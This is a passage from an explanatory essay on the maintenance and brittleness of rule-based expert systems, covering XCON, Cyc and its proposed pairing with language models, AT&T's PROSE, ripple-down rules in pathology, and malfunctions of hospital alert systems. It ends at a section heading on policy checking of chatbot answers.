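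The slow courier, whose two-week delay used up part of the customer's 30 days, appears in none of these combinations because no rule mentions delivery. Such a checker finds gaps only among the facts that the rules already use. It would not have found the missing knowledge that made MYCIN's cholera advice dangerous, since the program had no way to represent the patient's death. Checking therefore helps much more with maintenance than with brittleness.

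Size also limits checkers, because the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact, so 30 facts make more than a billion. Checkers can skip combinations that no rule comes close to matching, but they still work best on small groups of rules. They also suit MYCIN better than XCON. MYCIN's rules drew conclusions about a patient, and two conclusions can contradict each other. XCON's rules took steps in building a configuration, so it was normal for two matching rules to propose different steps, and the engine picked one. For a program like XCON, analyzing which rules share facts is more useful than searching for contradictions.

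Maintainers could also rerun old cases after every change, as MYCIN's builders did. This was slow for XCON at first. After Digital moved the program to a VAX in August 1980, an average order took about 15 minutes to process, according to McDermott, so rerunning 500 old orders would have taken about 125 hours. A faster engine, then in preparation, was expected to cut this to about a tenth. But old orders could not test rules for components that nobody had ordered yet, and much of the program's growth came from new products. McDermott found the plants' problem reports extremely valuable for spotting gaps in XCON's knowledge, because they served as continuous testing on live orders.

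### Were rules worse than ordinary software?

Ordinary software was expensive to maintain too. A large survey of American businesses in 1981 found that maintenance took up half of their programming and analysis effort. A company that spent as much maintaining an expert system as building it was therefore not unusual.

Feigenbaum put the cost of maintaining XCON at $2.7 million a year. Divided by about 3,100 changed rules, that is about $870 per change, or between two and three days' work if a maintainer cost Digital $100,000 a year. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the maintenance budget may also have paid for the component database and user support. Two or three days is not an unreasonable time to find, write and test a change to a program that Digital's factories depended on. XCON's upkeep seems to have been expensive mainly because there were so many changes, most of which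 would have been necessary in any language.

The same is true wherever the knowledge keeps changing. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, point out that lawmakers amend and repeal laws at unpredictable intervals, and argue that this limited the practical use of expert systems in law. A conventional program that calculated benefits under the same laws would also have needed revising after each amendment.

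A maintainer can read the order of steps in the text of a conventional program. In a rule-based program, the order depends on the facts and the method of conflict resolution at run time, which is why an edit to rule A could disable rule B. Rules also shared facts, but this problem was familiar from conventional programs, which are hard to change when all their parts use the same data. Software engineers called it "common coupling". Lindenmayer and colleagues thought rules were closer to a milder form of coupling, because each rule refers only to particular kinds of fact. So the extra difficulty came mostly from the hidden order of execution, which grouping and declared roles could reduce.

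Interactions between rules mattered more in large programs than in small ones. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins had judged knowledge bases comparatively easy to maintain, but the British systems they saw were generally small, and a few hundred sensibly grouped rules have few interactions. The 1987 report on XCON described a program more than 20 times the size of British Telecom's fault-finder.

The size of Digital's rule base does not by itself show that conventional software would have been better. Digital had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for the task, and Wright, who was critical of production rules, agreed that they had advantages over the methods Digital had tried before. Lindenmayer and colleagues suggest that this was because programmers tended to use AI techniques on problems that nobody had fully specified. Rules let a team start before it understood the whole task,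 but the team then had to do the work of changing them as it learned more.

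## Cyc and the attempt to supply common sense by hand

McCarthy blamed MYCIN's cholera advice on a lack of common sense. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, the largest attempt to give computers common sense. The project tested whether brittleness goes away if people write down enough everyday knowledge. It began at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Texas, with a budget of $50 million, according to the philosopher Jack Copeland's *CYC* (1997). Copeland considered it the most severe test up to then of the idea that intelligence can rest on explicit symbols.

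### Lenat's argument

When a specialist's knowledge doesn't fit a case, the specialist falls back on more general knowledge. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, argued that expert systems were brittle because they had nothing to fall back on. Their main example is a medical rule:

- IF a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes,
- THEN the patient has x.

The rule works for most symptoms, but it fails when x is something people lie about, such as a family history of insanity. The builders would have to list the embarrassing subjects by hand and revise the list as attitudes changed. Lenat and colleagues called the rule's apparent good sense a "knowledge illusion", because human readers supply the meaning of "doctor", "ask" and "have" themselves. The program would behave the same if those words were replaced with meaningless codes.

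They proposed connecting such terms to a general model of the world. The expert would classify "asked in interview" as a kind of querying, which Cyc already classed as a kind of communicating. The entries for communicating and remembering included conditions for success: the listener understands the message, the speaker wants to convey it, and the memory is accurate. Cyc could negate these conditions to generate exceptions to the medical rule. The patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the facts, or not wanted to tell the truth.

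This was a partial answer to McCarthy's qualification problem. Lenat and colleagues accepted that the list of exceptions would still be endless, but the program could produce exceptions itself when a case went wrong.

Lenat gave an example of this brittleness in the slides for his talk *The Promise and Limitations of AI* (2019). The user of a skin-disease program enters whether there are spots on the body, what colour they are, and whether most are on the trunk. The program then diagnoses measles with 92.71 per cent certainty. The same answers could describe a rusty car. To avoid diagnosing the car with measles, the program would need the facts that only living things catch measles and that cars are not alive, which nobody building a medical system would think to include.

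Lenat and colleagues also expected new knowledge to become easier to add as the store grew, because workers would have more similar entries to start from. To describe Britannia metal, for example, a worker could copy the entry for pewter and change whatever differed.

They planned to encode about 400 encyclopaedia articles of different types, along with the common sense needed to understand them. A larger staff would then add some 30,000 more by copying and editing. They estimated that the work would take about 150 person-years at a paragraph per person per day, and hoped to finish in roughly a decade.

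### Assertions and microtheories

Cyc's staff write knowledge as assertions in a logical language called CycL. The tribute *Doug Lenat (1950-2023)* (2023) includes one that consists of the relation "dateOfDeath" followed by a symbol for Lenat and the date he died.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how Cyc's staff found knowledge to write down by looking for what the writer of a text had assumed. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", a reader knows that "its" refers to the horse, because barns don't have heads. A staff member would write "horses have heads", generalise it to "animals have heads", and add that an animal normally has only one, keeps it for life, and doesn't share it.

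Almost all these assertions are true only by default, so a two-headed calf doesn't make the knowledge base inconsistent. Cyc originally attached certainty factors to them, as MYCIN did. In *CYC* (Communications of the ACM, 1995), Lenat explains that this became unmanageable when dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc now collects arguments for and against each answer and uses further rules to choose between them. For example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but Lenat and Marcus suppose that most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. If Fred lives in Vitoria, Cyc chooses the second argument because it is more specific, much as XCON chose the rule that matched more facts.

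Cyc also divides its assertions among contexts called microtheories, each with its own assumptions. For example, the assertion that people can see each other's noses might belong to a microtheory that assumes adequate light, and the assertion that they can't see anything to one that assumes total darkness. These assertions would conflict in a single rule base. When a new assertion contradicts an old one, a software tool alerts the staff, who can often resolve the conflict by putting the two in different microtheories. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories.

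Microtheories should reduce maintenance work for the same reason XCON's subtasks did, by limiting how many assertions a maintainer has to consider together. They help less with brittleness, because the program still has to determine which context a new case belongs to.

### From one general prover to 1,100 reasoners

A general theorem prover can in principle derive conclusions from any set of logical statements, but it was far too slow on a store as large as Cyc's. The staff therefore wrote special-purpose reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. One handles relations such as physical location. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, the general prover would have to work through a long chain of facts (Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States, and so on). The special reasoner stores the results of all such chains in advance and looks up the answer.

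Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. For each problem, the fastest one that can make progress takes a step, and this repeats until Cyc reaches an answer or runs out of time. Cyc used the general prover only as a last resort. Lenat discovered that over a million consecutive queries to it had timed out, so he switched it off around 2013. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran faster.

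These reasoners also encode human expertise by hand. When Cyc was too slow on a new application, the staff showed its reasoning to human experts and had them explain how they reached the answer in fewer steps. This often led to a new reasoner.

### One question answered step by step

Lenat and Marcus give a small example of Cyc's style of reasoning. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Six general assertions are available:

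1. People love their children.
2. If someone you love accomplishes something significant and you find out, you are happy.
3. When something makes you happy, you smile.
4. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. If you see an event, you know who did what.
6. A daughter is one of a person's children.

The program assumes that the parent is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. Assertions 6 and 1 imply that people love their daughters, so this parent loves this girl. Lenat and Marcus omit most of the remaining steps, but they are easy to fill in. The girl has never walked before, so by assertion 4 she has accomplished something significant. The parent saw this, so by assertion 5 the parent knows about it. By assertion 2 the parent is happy, and by assertion 3 the parent is smiling. This contradicts the starting assumption, so the answer is yes, and the chain of steps is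 the explanation.

The logic is valid, but the conclusion is only probable, because each of the six assertions has exceptions. If each assertion holds 95 per cent of the time and the exceptions are independent, all six hold together about 74 per cent of the time. Lenat and Marcus mention that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and they acknowledge that long chains can lead to errors. If each step held 99 per cent of the time, again independently, the whole chain would hold only about 37 per cent of the time.

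The example is also brittle. If the girl's first step takes her towards an open staircase, her parent is probably not smiling. Cyc would need assertions about toddlers and stairs to infer this, and somebody would have to include the staircase in the description of the scene.

### Forty years of building

By 1995 Lenat thought Cyc was close to a turning point. He wrote that the aim had been to "prime the pump" by entering a million assertions by hand, and that from the mid-1990s the program would collect more by reading and learning. The project became a company, Cycorp, at about that time.

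| Year | Size | Work to date | Expectation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | about 400 articles planned for the first phase | just begun | an encyclopaedia in about ten years | Lenat and colleagues |
| 1995 | about 1 million assertions | about 100 person-years | reading and learning would soon take over | Lenat |
| 2023 | tens of millions of assertions | 2,000 person-years | language models could help Cyc to read | Lenat and Marcus |

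Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, a long essay based on archival research, puts Cyc's final size at about 30 million assertions and its cost at $200 million, or roughly $7 per assertion. Liu concludes that the project failed, because the breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

These figures also allow a rough test of the claim that a larger store is easier to extend. Cyc's staff had written about 10,000 assertions per person-year by 1995, and about 15,000 per person-year over the whole project. That is a 50% increase, but copying and editing should have produced a much larger one. The comparison is crude because the staff also wrote reasoners and worked for customers. Lenat considered the number of assertions a misleading measure, since one general assertion can replace many specific ones. For example, a single rule about biological classification spared Cyc about a hundred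 million statements such as "no moose is a mouse". But the staff still checked every assertion by hand in 2023, so Cyc had not escaped the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

### What customers used it for

Cycorp did find customers. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, an obituary of Lenat, names the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among Cyc's users, for purposes such as preventing terrorism and detecting insider trading. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a possible case of insider dealing that Cyc flagged. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and Cyc contained the assertion that people who sit together know each other. This is a good example of common sense being useful, though a programmer who wanted that one rule could have written it in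 a few minutes.

The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc on a harder problem. Its researchers had found statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases, but many were spurious. Cyc searched for a chain of causes connecting each mutation to the disease. For example, a mutation might affect a protein that eventually interferes with bone. Some chains implied something else that the researchers could check in the patient records, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D. Lenat and Marcus report that checking a proposed link this way was far faster than having Cyc search for causes unguided.

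For each new job, Cycorp still interviewed the customer's experts and read the customer's documents, according to MIT Technology Review. Cyc's general knowledge may have shortened those interviews. Liu cites Lenat's claim that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used for the clinic's queries were already in its knowledge base. If true, this is the best evidence that common sense written for one purpose helps with another, but the claim comes from Lenat, whose company sold Cyc, and does not show how the answers would have differed without those assertions. Liu found that Cycorp's known commercial applications relied on standard expert system, database and search methods, and found no sign that Cyc's general knowledge gave Cycorp an advantage over competitors.

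### How little outsiders could test

In 1985 Lenat and colleagues proposed testing Cyc by connecting it to expert systems and measuring how much those systems improved. This was a good test because it could show whether common sense makes a program fail less often on unforeseen cases. Nobody seems to have published the result of such a comparison.

Outsiders could rarely try the full system. An earlier Stanford Magazine article said that Cyc still had sceptics partly because few of them had seen it in action. It said that a free, cut-down version called OpenCyc would give the public a first chance to judge. Cycorp released OpenCyc but withdrew it in 2017. In 2015 two New York University researchers, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Marcus later co-wrote the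 2023 proposal with Lenat.

The retrospectives written after Lenat died in August 2023 assess the ambition of Cyc more than the program itself. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" but admits that he never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, is warmer and calls Lenat the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work.

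Cyc's critics had no more test results than its admirers. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Asim Munawar of IBM says that encoding all human knowledge by hand "has been tried and failed". Lenat was aiming for common sense rather than everything people know, although the 1985 plan did include a whole encyclopaedia. There is good evidence that the Cyc project missed its own forecasts, but almost none on how well Cyc's knowledge prevented mistakes.

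### The proposal to join Cyc to a language model

Lenat's last major argument for Cyc, written with Marcus and published a month before he died, starts from the faults of language models. They had trained on text to produce plausible sentences, which are not always true. Lenat and Marcus report that ChatGPT correctly told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, including explaining its reasoning, revising its conclusions when new facts arrive, and recognising the limits of its knowledge. They argue that Cyc already has many of these, while language models have the breadth and fluency that Cyc lacks, and suggest five ways to combine the two:

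- Cyc checks a model's statements and rejects false ones.
- Cyc generates millions or billions of common-sense statements, which developers use to train models.
- A model translates ordinary text into CycL, and Cyc corrects the translation and adds it to its store.
- Cyc draws new conclusions from a conversation and passes them to the model.
- Cyc supplies the reasoning and the sources behind an answer.

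The first and last of these would make Cyc a knowledge layer like the shop's refund rules, but covering everyday life instead of a single policy.

Cyc's record raises doubts about using it to check a language model's claims. Lenat and Marcus suggest treating a model's claim with suspicion when no logical argument supports it. But they concede that Cyc's store is often not deep or broad enough, so a missing argument may only mean a missing assertion. A checker that rejects everything it cannot derive will reject many true statements, while one that rejects only what it can refute will let through any falsehood its store doesn't cover. A broader store would reduce both problems, but 2,000 person-years of work did not make Cyc's broad enough.

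Common sense is also the wrong remedy for some of the errors they describe. A physician had asked ChatGPT for a source and received a reference to a nonexistent article, attributed to real researchers in a real journal. The reference was plausible, so common sense would not expose it, but a search of the journal's index would. The contradiction about Romeo is a better case for Cyc, since a few assertions about suicide and death would be enough to detect it once both sentences were in CycL.

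Translating them into CycL is the formalisation step, which the proposal tests on GPT-3, an early language model. GPT-3 had to translate a question about whether "you" touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. Its answer briefly amazed the Cyc team, but it had the date doing the touching, used wrong names for several relations, and included nothing that stood for "you". Lenat and Marcus thought that Cyc might repair such translations more easily than it could produce its own. Later models write formal languages much better, so these particular errors matter less now. However, Cyc can still check only the translation, and a wrong translation may be consistent.

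*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), a reply to the proposal, raises the practical objection that Cyc is proprietary and complex. It suggests that Cyc may have had so little influence on other research because it was closed.

### The reply that Cyc never had a reader

Defenders of Cyc can answer that for most of its history no program could read ordinary prose reliably, so people had to translate everything that went in. Lenat and Marcus described Cyc's own language abilities as "often not good enough". On this view, the 40-year record shows how far hand entry goes by itself, and nobody has tested what a knowledge base of that size would add to a system that reads well.

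The reply is a fair explanation of why the pump never started, but it explains less about the commercial work. Much of the data there was already in databases and charts, yet Cycorp still had to interview experts and showed no clear advantage.

Language models cast doubt on the original reason for building Cyc. In 1995 Lenat argued that a program could not learn to read until somebody had given it common sense. His example was "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", where "they" means the police. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. He thought word statistics could not determine what such pronouns refer to. Language models now do this routinely, after learning from text without a hand-written store of common sense.

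Language models learned to read without Cyc's help, so the case for combining the two has to rest on something other than supplying common sense. Lenat and Marcus's strongest remaining argument is that people have checked each of Cyc's assertions and can inspect each step of its reasoning. Neither is true of a language model's learned knowledge. But a company that wants these safeguards for its refund policy can get them from three rules, and would gain little from adding Cyc's 30 million.

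## Rule-based systems that stayed in use

The rule-based systems that lasted in business and medicine covered much narrower subjects, such as telephone equipment or thyroid tests, than the everyday life Lenat wanted Cyc to cover. About a third of the programs in Gill's survey were still thriving in 1992, and rule systems descended from one Australian program of the 1980s now comment on millions of laboratory reports a year. Several of the surviving systems had rules that changed constantly, as XCON's did, so a static subject does not explain why they lasted.

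### PROSE at AT&T

AT&T's network division sold telephone equipment with so many options that its staff had trouble ordering it correctly. The first product that PROSE configured was the DACS IV-2000, a machine that routes signals between digital lines. It filled up to nine cabinets, called bays, each with up to four shelves of electronics. There were 13 types of bay and perhaps more than 100,000 possible configurations, and a full set could cost over a million dollars.

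Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues explain in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that the company's engineering drawings were the official source on what customers could order. Not everyone could read them, so staff copied the information into paper guides, spreadsheets and small PC programs, which went out of date. The PROSE team put the information into a single knowledge base for consultants preparing price quotes, engineers specifying equipment in detail, and clerks checking parts lists that customers had drawn up.

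The team wrote this knowledge in C-Classic, a description logic. In such a language, a developer defines classes of things and the restrictions that their members must satisfy. One class was a type of shelf for DS1 lines, a standard kind of digital line. Slightly simplified, its definition allowed:

- 0 to 224 DS1 lines;
- 0 to 7 DS1 packs, the circuit boards that serve those lines;
- 0 or 1 bundle of common packs, for power and connections;
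- 0 to 7 monitoring packs.

Every shelf of this class had to satisfy two rules. It could hold at most seven DS1 and monitoring packs in total, because they shared seven slots. The number of DS1 packs also had to equal the number of lines divided by 28, minus the number of common bundles.

Suppose a customer wants 224 lines, one common bundle and two monitoring packs. The second rule requires 224/28 − 1 = 7 DS1 packs, but the first allows only 7 − 2 = 5. C-Classic detects the contradiction, and PROSE explains it and lets the user choose which request to change. With 168 lines, the second rule requires five DS1 packs and the order is valid.

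The two PROSE rules give the same result in either order, because each only adds a restriction to the description of the shelf. In XCON, rules A and B competed to fill the same space, so an edit to A could stop B from firing. Editing one of the PROSE rules could make that rule wrong, but the other would still apply.

C-Classic also classified descriptions automatically. It worked out which descriptions were more general than others and passed restrictions down from the general to the specific. If a developer defined a special version of the DS1 shelf with at least 250 lines, the definition would conflict with the inherited limit of 224. C-Classic would report the conflict while loading the knowledge base, before anyone placed an order. Wright and colleagues compare this to compilers that reject data of the wrong type, and say it made them confident about changing the knowledge frequently.

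These checks were practical because the designers had limited what the language could express. C-Classic had no way to express "not" and no full version of "or". To reason about a statement containing "or", a program may have to consider each alternative separately, and 20 such statements with two alternatives each give about a million combinations. Wright and colleagues had no major problems describing their products without these features, but they added some test functions written in the programming language C. C-Classic presumably could not check the code in those functions for contradictions.

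PROSE kept its constraints separate from the program that searched for a configuration. To prepare a quote, the program looked for valid one-bay configurations, then two-bay ones, and so on, and returned every solution of the smallest size that worked. Constraint-based configurators share this basic design, in which developers state what counts as valid and a search program finds an answer. The same constraints also let AT&T check finished configurations, including lists that customers had written by hand, which XCON had no general way to do.

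### How PROSE kept up with its products

Some of AT&T's products changed at close to XCON's rate of 40 to 50 per cent a year. Soon after the first release, the company made sweeping changes to the DACS IV-2000. The developers updated the knowledge base without altering the programs that controlled the search, and all three groups of users got the changes at once. Seven people had taken the first version of the system from initial contact with its users to a first order in eight months, though C-Classic already existed when they started. The knowledge base made up only 15 per cent of the code for that product.

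Description logic made each change easier to check but did not reduce the number of changes. Wright and colleagues considered timing the real problem, because PROSE was of little use for a new product until the knowledge base covered it. They recommended asking product designers for early notice.

The team also had less trouble learning the rules than most knowledge engineers do. AT&T's experts already wrote short summaries of the drawings, called compatibility rules, which factory staff used to check orders by hand. Some rules followed from the physical equipment, while others reflected marketing decisions that nobody could have worked out from the equipment. A product expert usually reviewed the code with the developers, and the C-Classic version was close enough to the expert's own rules for them to discuss it.

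Wright and colleagues, who built PROSE, report no error rate and don't say how long each change took. Most of the savings they list are expected savings. Their paper is good evidence that a company could run a rule-based system in all its sales regions while its products kept changing, but weak evidence of how much maintenance the design saved.

### Garvan ES1

Garvan ES1 came from the Garvan Institute, a medical research institute in Sydney. From 1984 it added comments to thyroid test reports to help family doctors interpret them, and it handled about 6,000 reports a year. Paul Compton, the computer scientist who maintained it, reports in *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research* (2013) that its accuracy rose from 96 to 99.7 per cent in four years while its knowledge base doubled in size. If accuracy means the share of reports with a correct comment, wrong comments fell from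 about 240 a year to about 18.

This is one of the clearest published cases of an expert system becoming less brittle through maintenance, though fixing the last 4 per cent of reports took as much new knowledge as handling the first 96. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) cites an earlier account by Compton in which there was always one more essential change to make, even though the subject was stable.

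The program eventually had about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and had become difficult to maintain. Compton and Jansen traced the difficulty to the way experts explain themselves. They argued that an expert who gives a reason is justifying a conclusion to a particular listener about a particular case, not reporting how he reached it. The reason is accurate in that context but causes trouble when a knowledge engineer turns it into a rule that applies everywhere. Clancey had noticed much the same thing about MYCIN's physicians, but Compton and Jansen drew the practical conclusion that each rule should be stored with its context.

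### Adding a rule as an exception

The ripple-down rules method leaves existing rules unchanged. When the program gives a wrong answer, the expert adds a new rule as an exception to the rule that produced it. The program also stores the case that prompted each rule, known as the rule's cornerstone case.

Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, work through an example from the thyroid data. It involves three blood measurements: T3, a thyroid hormone; FTI, an estimate of the active amount of another; and TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The numbered diagnoses are the program's own codes. Two rules already exist:

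- Rule 1: IF T3 is low and FTI is low, THEN diagnosis 32.
- Rule 2, an exception to rule 1: IF TSH is high, THEN diagnosis 11.

A new patient, case 41, has low T3, low FTI and high TSH. Rule 1 applies, and so does its exception, so the program gives diagnosis 11. The expert says it should be 15. The program then shows the new case beside case 25, the cornerstone case of rule 2, and marks where they differ. Gaines and Compton count three relevant differences, including that the laboratory had recorded the new patient as sick and the old one as not sick. The expert has to choose at least one difference as the condition of the new rule, and picks this one:

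- Rule 3, an exception to rule 2: IF the patient is sick, THEN diagnosis 15.

The cornerstone cases of the three rules now come out as follows.

| Case | T3 and FTI | TSH | Sick? | Rules that apply | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | low | normal | yes | 1 | 32 |
| 25 | low | high | no | 1, 2 | 11 |
| 41 | low | high | yes | 1, 2, 3 | 15 |

In an ordinary rule base, "if the patient is sick, then diagnosis 15" would be a bad rule because it would also match case 2 and many other patients. Here the engine tests it only after rules 1 and 2 have both applied, so it can change the diagnosis only for patients who would otherwise have received diagnosis 11. The expert therefore does not have to consider the hundreds of other rules.

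The check against case 25 guarantees only that the program will still diagnose that case correctly. Rule 2 may have been right about many other patients whose records nobody stored as cornerstone cases. If some of them were sick, rule 3 will now misdiagnose them until somebody notices and adds another exception. The expert may also have to correct the same mistake in several places, because each rule applies only in its own branch. According to Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, studies suggest that this repetition is not a major problem in practice, since experts usually arrived at a precise enough rule after two or three cases.

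When Compton rebuilt Garvan ES1 with ripple-down rules, the new version needed about 550 simpler rules, and the rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour. Part of this gain may come from rebuilding an existing system, with the right answers already on file. Later systems, which started from new knowledge, are a better test of the method.

### Pathologists who write their own rules

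PEIRS commented on chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A trainee pathologist added about 1,800 of its 2,000 rules after it had gone into routine use. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS commented on about 100 of them. A pathologist checked the comments. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on ripple-down rules, records that PEIRS went out of use because the hospital installed a new information system that could not exchange cases with it, not because of problems with its accuracy or upkeep.

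Some of its developers then helped found Pacific Knowledge Systems, now called Beamtree, to sell the method to laboratories. According to the appendix, more than 90 sites use the technology, and over 800 knowledge bases generate comments for more than 28 million patient reports a year. The largest knowledge base has about 16,000 rules, more than twice as many as XCON had in 1987. Pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days of training.

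The median time to add a rule is a minute or two. The appendix also describes a knowledge base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Its pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and 10 hours or less in each later year. The total is at most about 98 hours, or two minutes a rule, which is consistent with the median. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, a 2011 analysis of the company's logs by Compton, Peters and colleagues, found that the time needed to add a rule did not depend on the size or age of the knowledge base. This is expected from the design, because the expert compares each new case with only a few old ones.

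An XCON change took two or three days' work, by a rough estimate from its maintenance budget, but that figure and the pathologists' two minutes measure different things. The two minutes cover only the time after the expert has noticed a wrong comment and knows the reason. They leave out the hours spent reading reports, which pathologists would have done anyway, and connecting the program to the laboratory's computers, a major issue in every installation according to the appendix. The pathologists' figures also come from people with a stake in the result, since Compton has a small shareholding in the company. Still, laboratories have kept buying the product for over two decades. Richards reports that their knowledge bases kept growing after the company began to charge by use, which suggests that customers thought the comments worth paying for.

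Ripple-down rules suit some tasks much better than others. A pathologist's rule attaches a comment to a report, whereas an XCON rule performed one step in building a computer configuration. Erudine, a British company, used ripple-down rules to reproduce the behaviour of old business software. The appendix speculates that this was harder because analysts had to construct very complex outputs, though it attributes the company's failure to customers who did not pay. Like the programs in Gill's survey, the industrial systems depended on a few committed people. In every industrial use but one, the person promoting the method had worked with it before.

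### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Ripple-down rules make mistakes easier to fix, but someone has to notice them first. More than 80 per cent of the patient reports from the company's customers now go out without a person checking them, and the appendix does not give the number of wrong comments. Pathologists can choose which kinds of comment still need a check, so the unchecked ones are probably the most routine.

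Researchers around Compton also tried to make the programs recognise unfamiliar cases. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* aimed for a program that would detect a case beyond its competence and ask for help. In one version, described by Richards, the program recorded the values it had seen with each diagnosis. If a new case had a value outside that record, it warned the pathologist that the conclusion might be wrong. This partly remedies the lack of warning that made MYCIN's cholera advice dangerous. It still works only on facts in the report, and the developers had to add filters against pointless warnings, such as one about ovulation in a male patient.

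A test at IBM suggests that rules written by people can also hold up well outside their original cases. Researchers compared ripple-down rules with a commercial tool and two machine-learning methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four did about equally well on addresses from the region that supplied the training data. On addresses from all over India, the rules did much better than the other methods, presumably because the people who wrote them knew what an address should look like.

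### Hospital alerts and drug-interaction checks

The most common hand-written rules in medicine today are probably the alerts in hospital record systems, which remind doctors that a test is due or warn that two drugs should not be taken together. Hospitals pay their own clinical and computing staff to maintain local reminders. For drug interactions, many buy a knowledge base from a commercial supplier, which spreads the cost of following the medical literature over all its customers.

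One such product, the Australian service Medscope, uses ripple-down rules to advise pharmacists. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that it has made 800,000 recommendations to over 1,200 pharmacists since 2009, and cites a 2013 study in which it found more potential drug problems than pharmacists did. The pharmacists use it voluntarily, which is some evidence that they value it. Finding more potential problems is not necessarily better, though. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts, and a person who dismisses nearly every alert is a poor safeguard against incorrect ones.

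These systems also break in ways that their users may not notice. Adam Wright, a specialist in medical computing, and his colleagues described four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (2016):

- An alert about amiodarone, a heart drug that can harm the thyroid, stopped working after another system changed its internal code for the drug.
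- A reminder to test children for lead stopped working after somebody edited its rule by accident.
- A software upgrade set off numerous false alerts.
- A fault in an outside drug classification led to advice to prescribe drugs such as aspirin to patients already taking one.

The medical knowledge in the amiodarone rule remained correct and nobody had changed the rule, but it no longer matched the data. To a doctor, this maintenance fault looked the same as when a patient needed no test. The fourth case shows a drawback of buying knowledge from outside, since the hospital could not prevent its supplier's mistakes.

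Other hospitals had malfunctions too. Of the chief medical information officers who answered the group's survey, 93 per cent had experienced at least one, and two-thirds saw them at least once a year. The survey was small, and officers who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. In a 2018 follow-up covering several organisations, the group found that the most common causes were mistakes in building a rule, mistakes in working out what it should do, and new codes or terms. The organisations discovered faults mainly through users' reports. XCON's maintainers had also relied on reports from the plants, but users are unlikely to notice when a reminder fails to appear.

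### Conditions these systems shared

All of these systems drew their facts from a short, fixed list. A PROSE shelf had six attributes, and a PEIRS report could contain up to 200 kinds of measurement but normally had no more than 20. This limits the unexpected situations a program can face, because most of the facts that might matter to its conclusion have a field. The narrow scope also limits the harm when something is missed. A comment on a thyroid test may not account for the patient's other problems, but the family doctor who receives it is responsible for the treatment.

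These systems also had an authority that could settle what the right answer was. At AT&T it was the engineering drawings, and in the laboratories it was the pathologist responsible for the comments, who did not have to agree with specialists elsewhere. MYCIN's builders had no such authority when eight specialists disagreed.

People who knew the subject maintained these systems or worked closely with those who did, and they corrected rules as part of their normal work. PROSE only partly fits this pattern. Its product experts reviewed the knowledge, but programmers still entered it in 1993, and the team hoped to build tools that would let the experts enter it themselves.

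Finally, people handled the cases the rules could not. PROSE let the user resolve a contradiction, and pathologists corrected wrong comments. Hospital alerts also leave the decision to a doctor, but the override figures suggest this works well only if the warnings are usually worth reading.

Meeting these four conditions does not guarantee that a system stays in use. PEIRS met all four and still ended when the hospital changed its computers. Mary Kay's packaging program had a narrow subject and a committee to review its advice, but nobody to add rules. The conditions may not all be necessary, since XCON ran for at least a decade even though its component data had no single official source.

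## How current logical layers for AI work

The shop's refund checker resembles a product that Amazon has sold since August 2025. Engineers also attach explicit rules to neural networks in other ways, and the designs differ in who writes the rules, when a program applies them and how much a passed check proves. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, sort systems by similar criteria and by how strict the rules are. A soft constraint only pushes the network towards following the rules, an enforced one filters out whatever breaks them, and a certified one comes with a proof.

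| Design | Who writes the symbols | What a program checks | When | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy checking | A language model drafts rules from a document, and staff correct them | A chatbot's answer | After the model writes it | The translated answer follows from the translated rules |
| Ontology or knowledge graph | Specialists define the terms, and databases supply most facts | A query, or the terms in an answer | While the system prepares its answer | The result follows from the stored facts and definitions |
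| Enforcement during action | Engineers translate laws or safety rules | A planned action | Just before or during the action | The action fits the rules, if the sensors are right |
| Proof checking | A model writes the proof, and people check the statement of the theorem | Every step of the proof | After each attempt | The theorem, as stated, follows from the axioms |

### Checking a chatbot's answer against a policy

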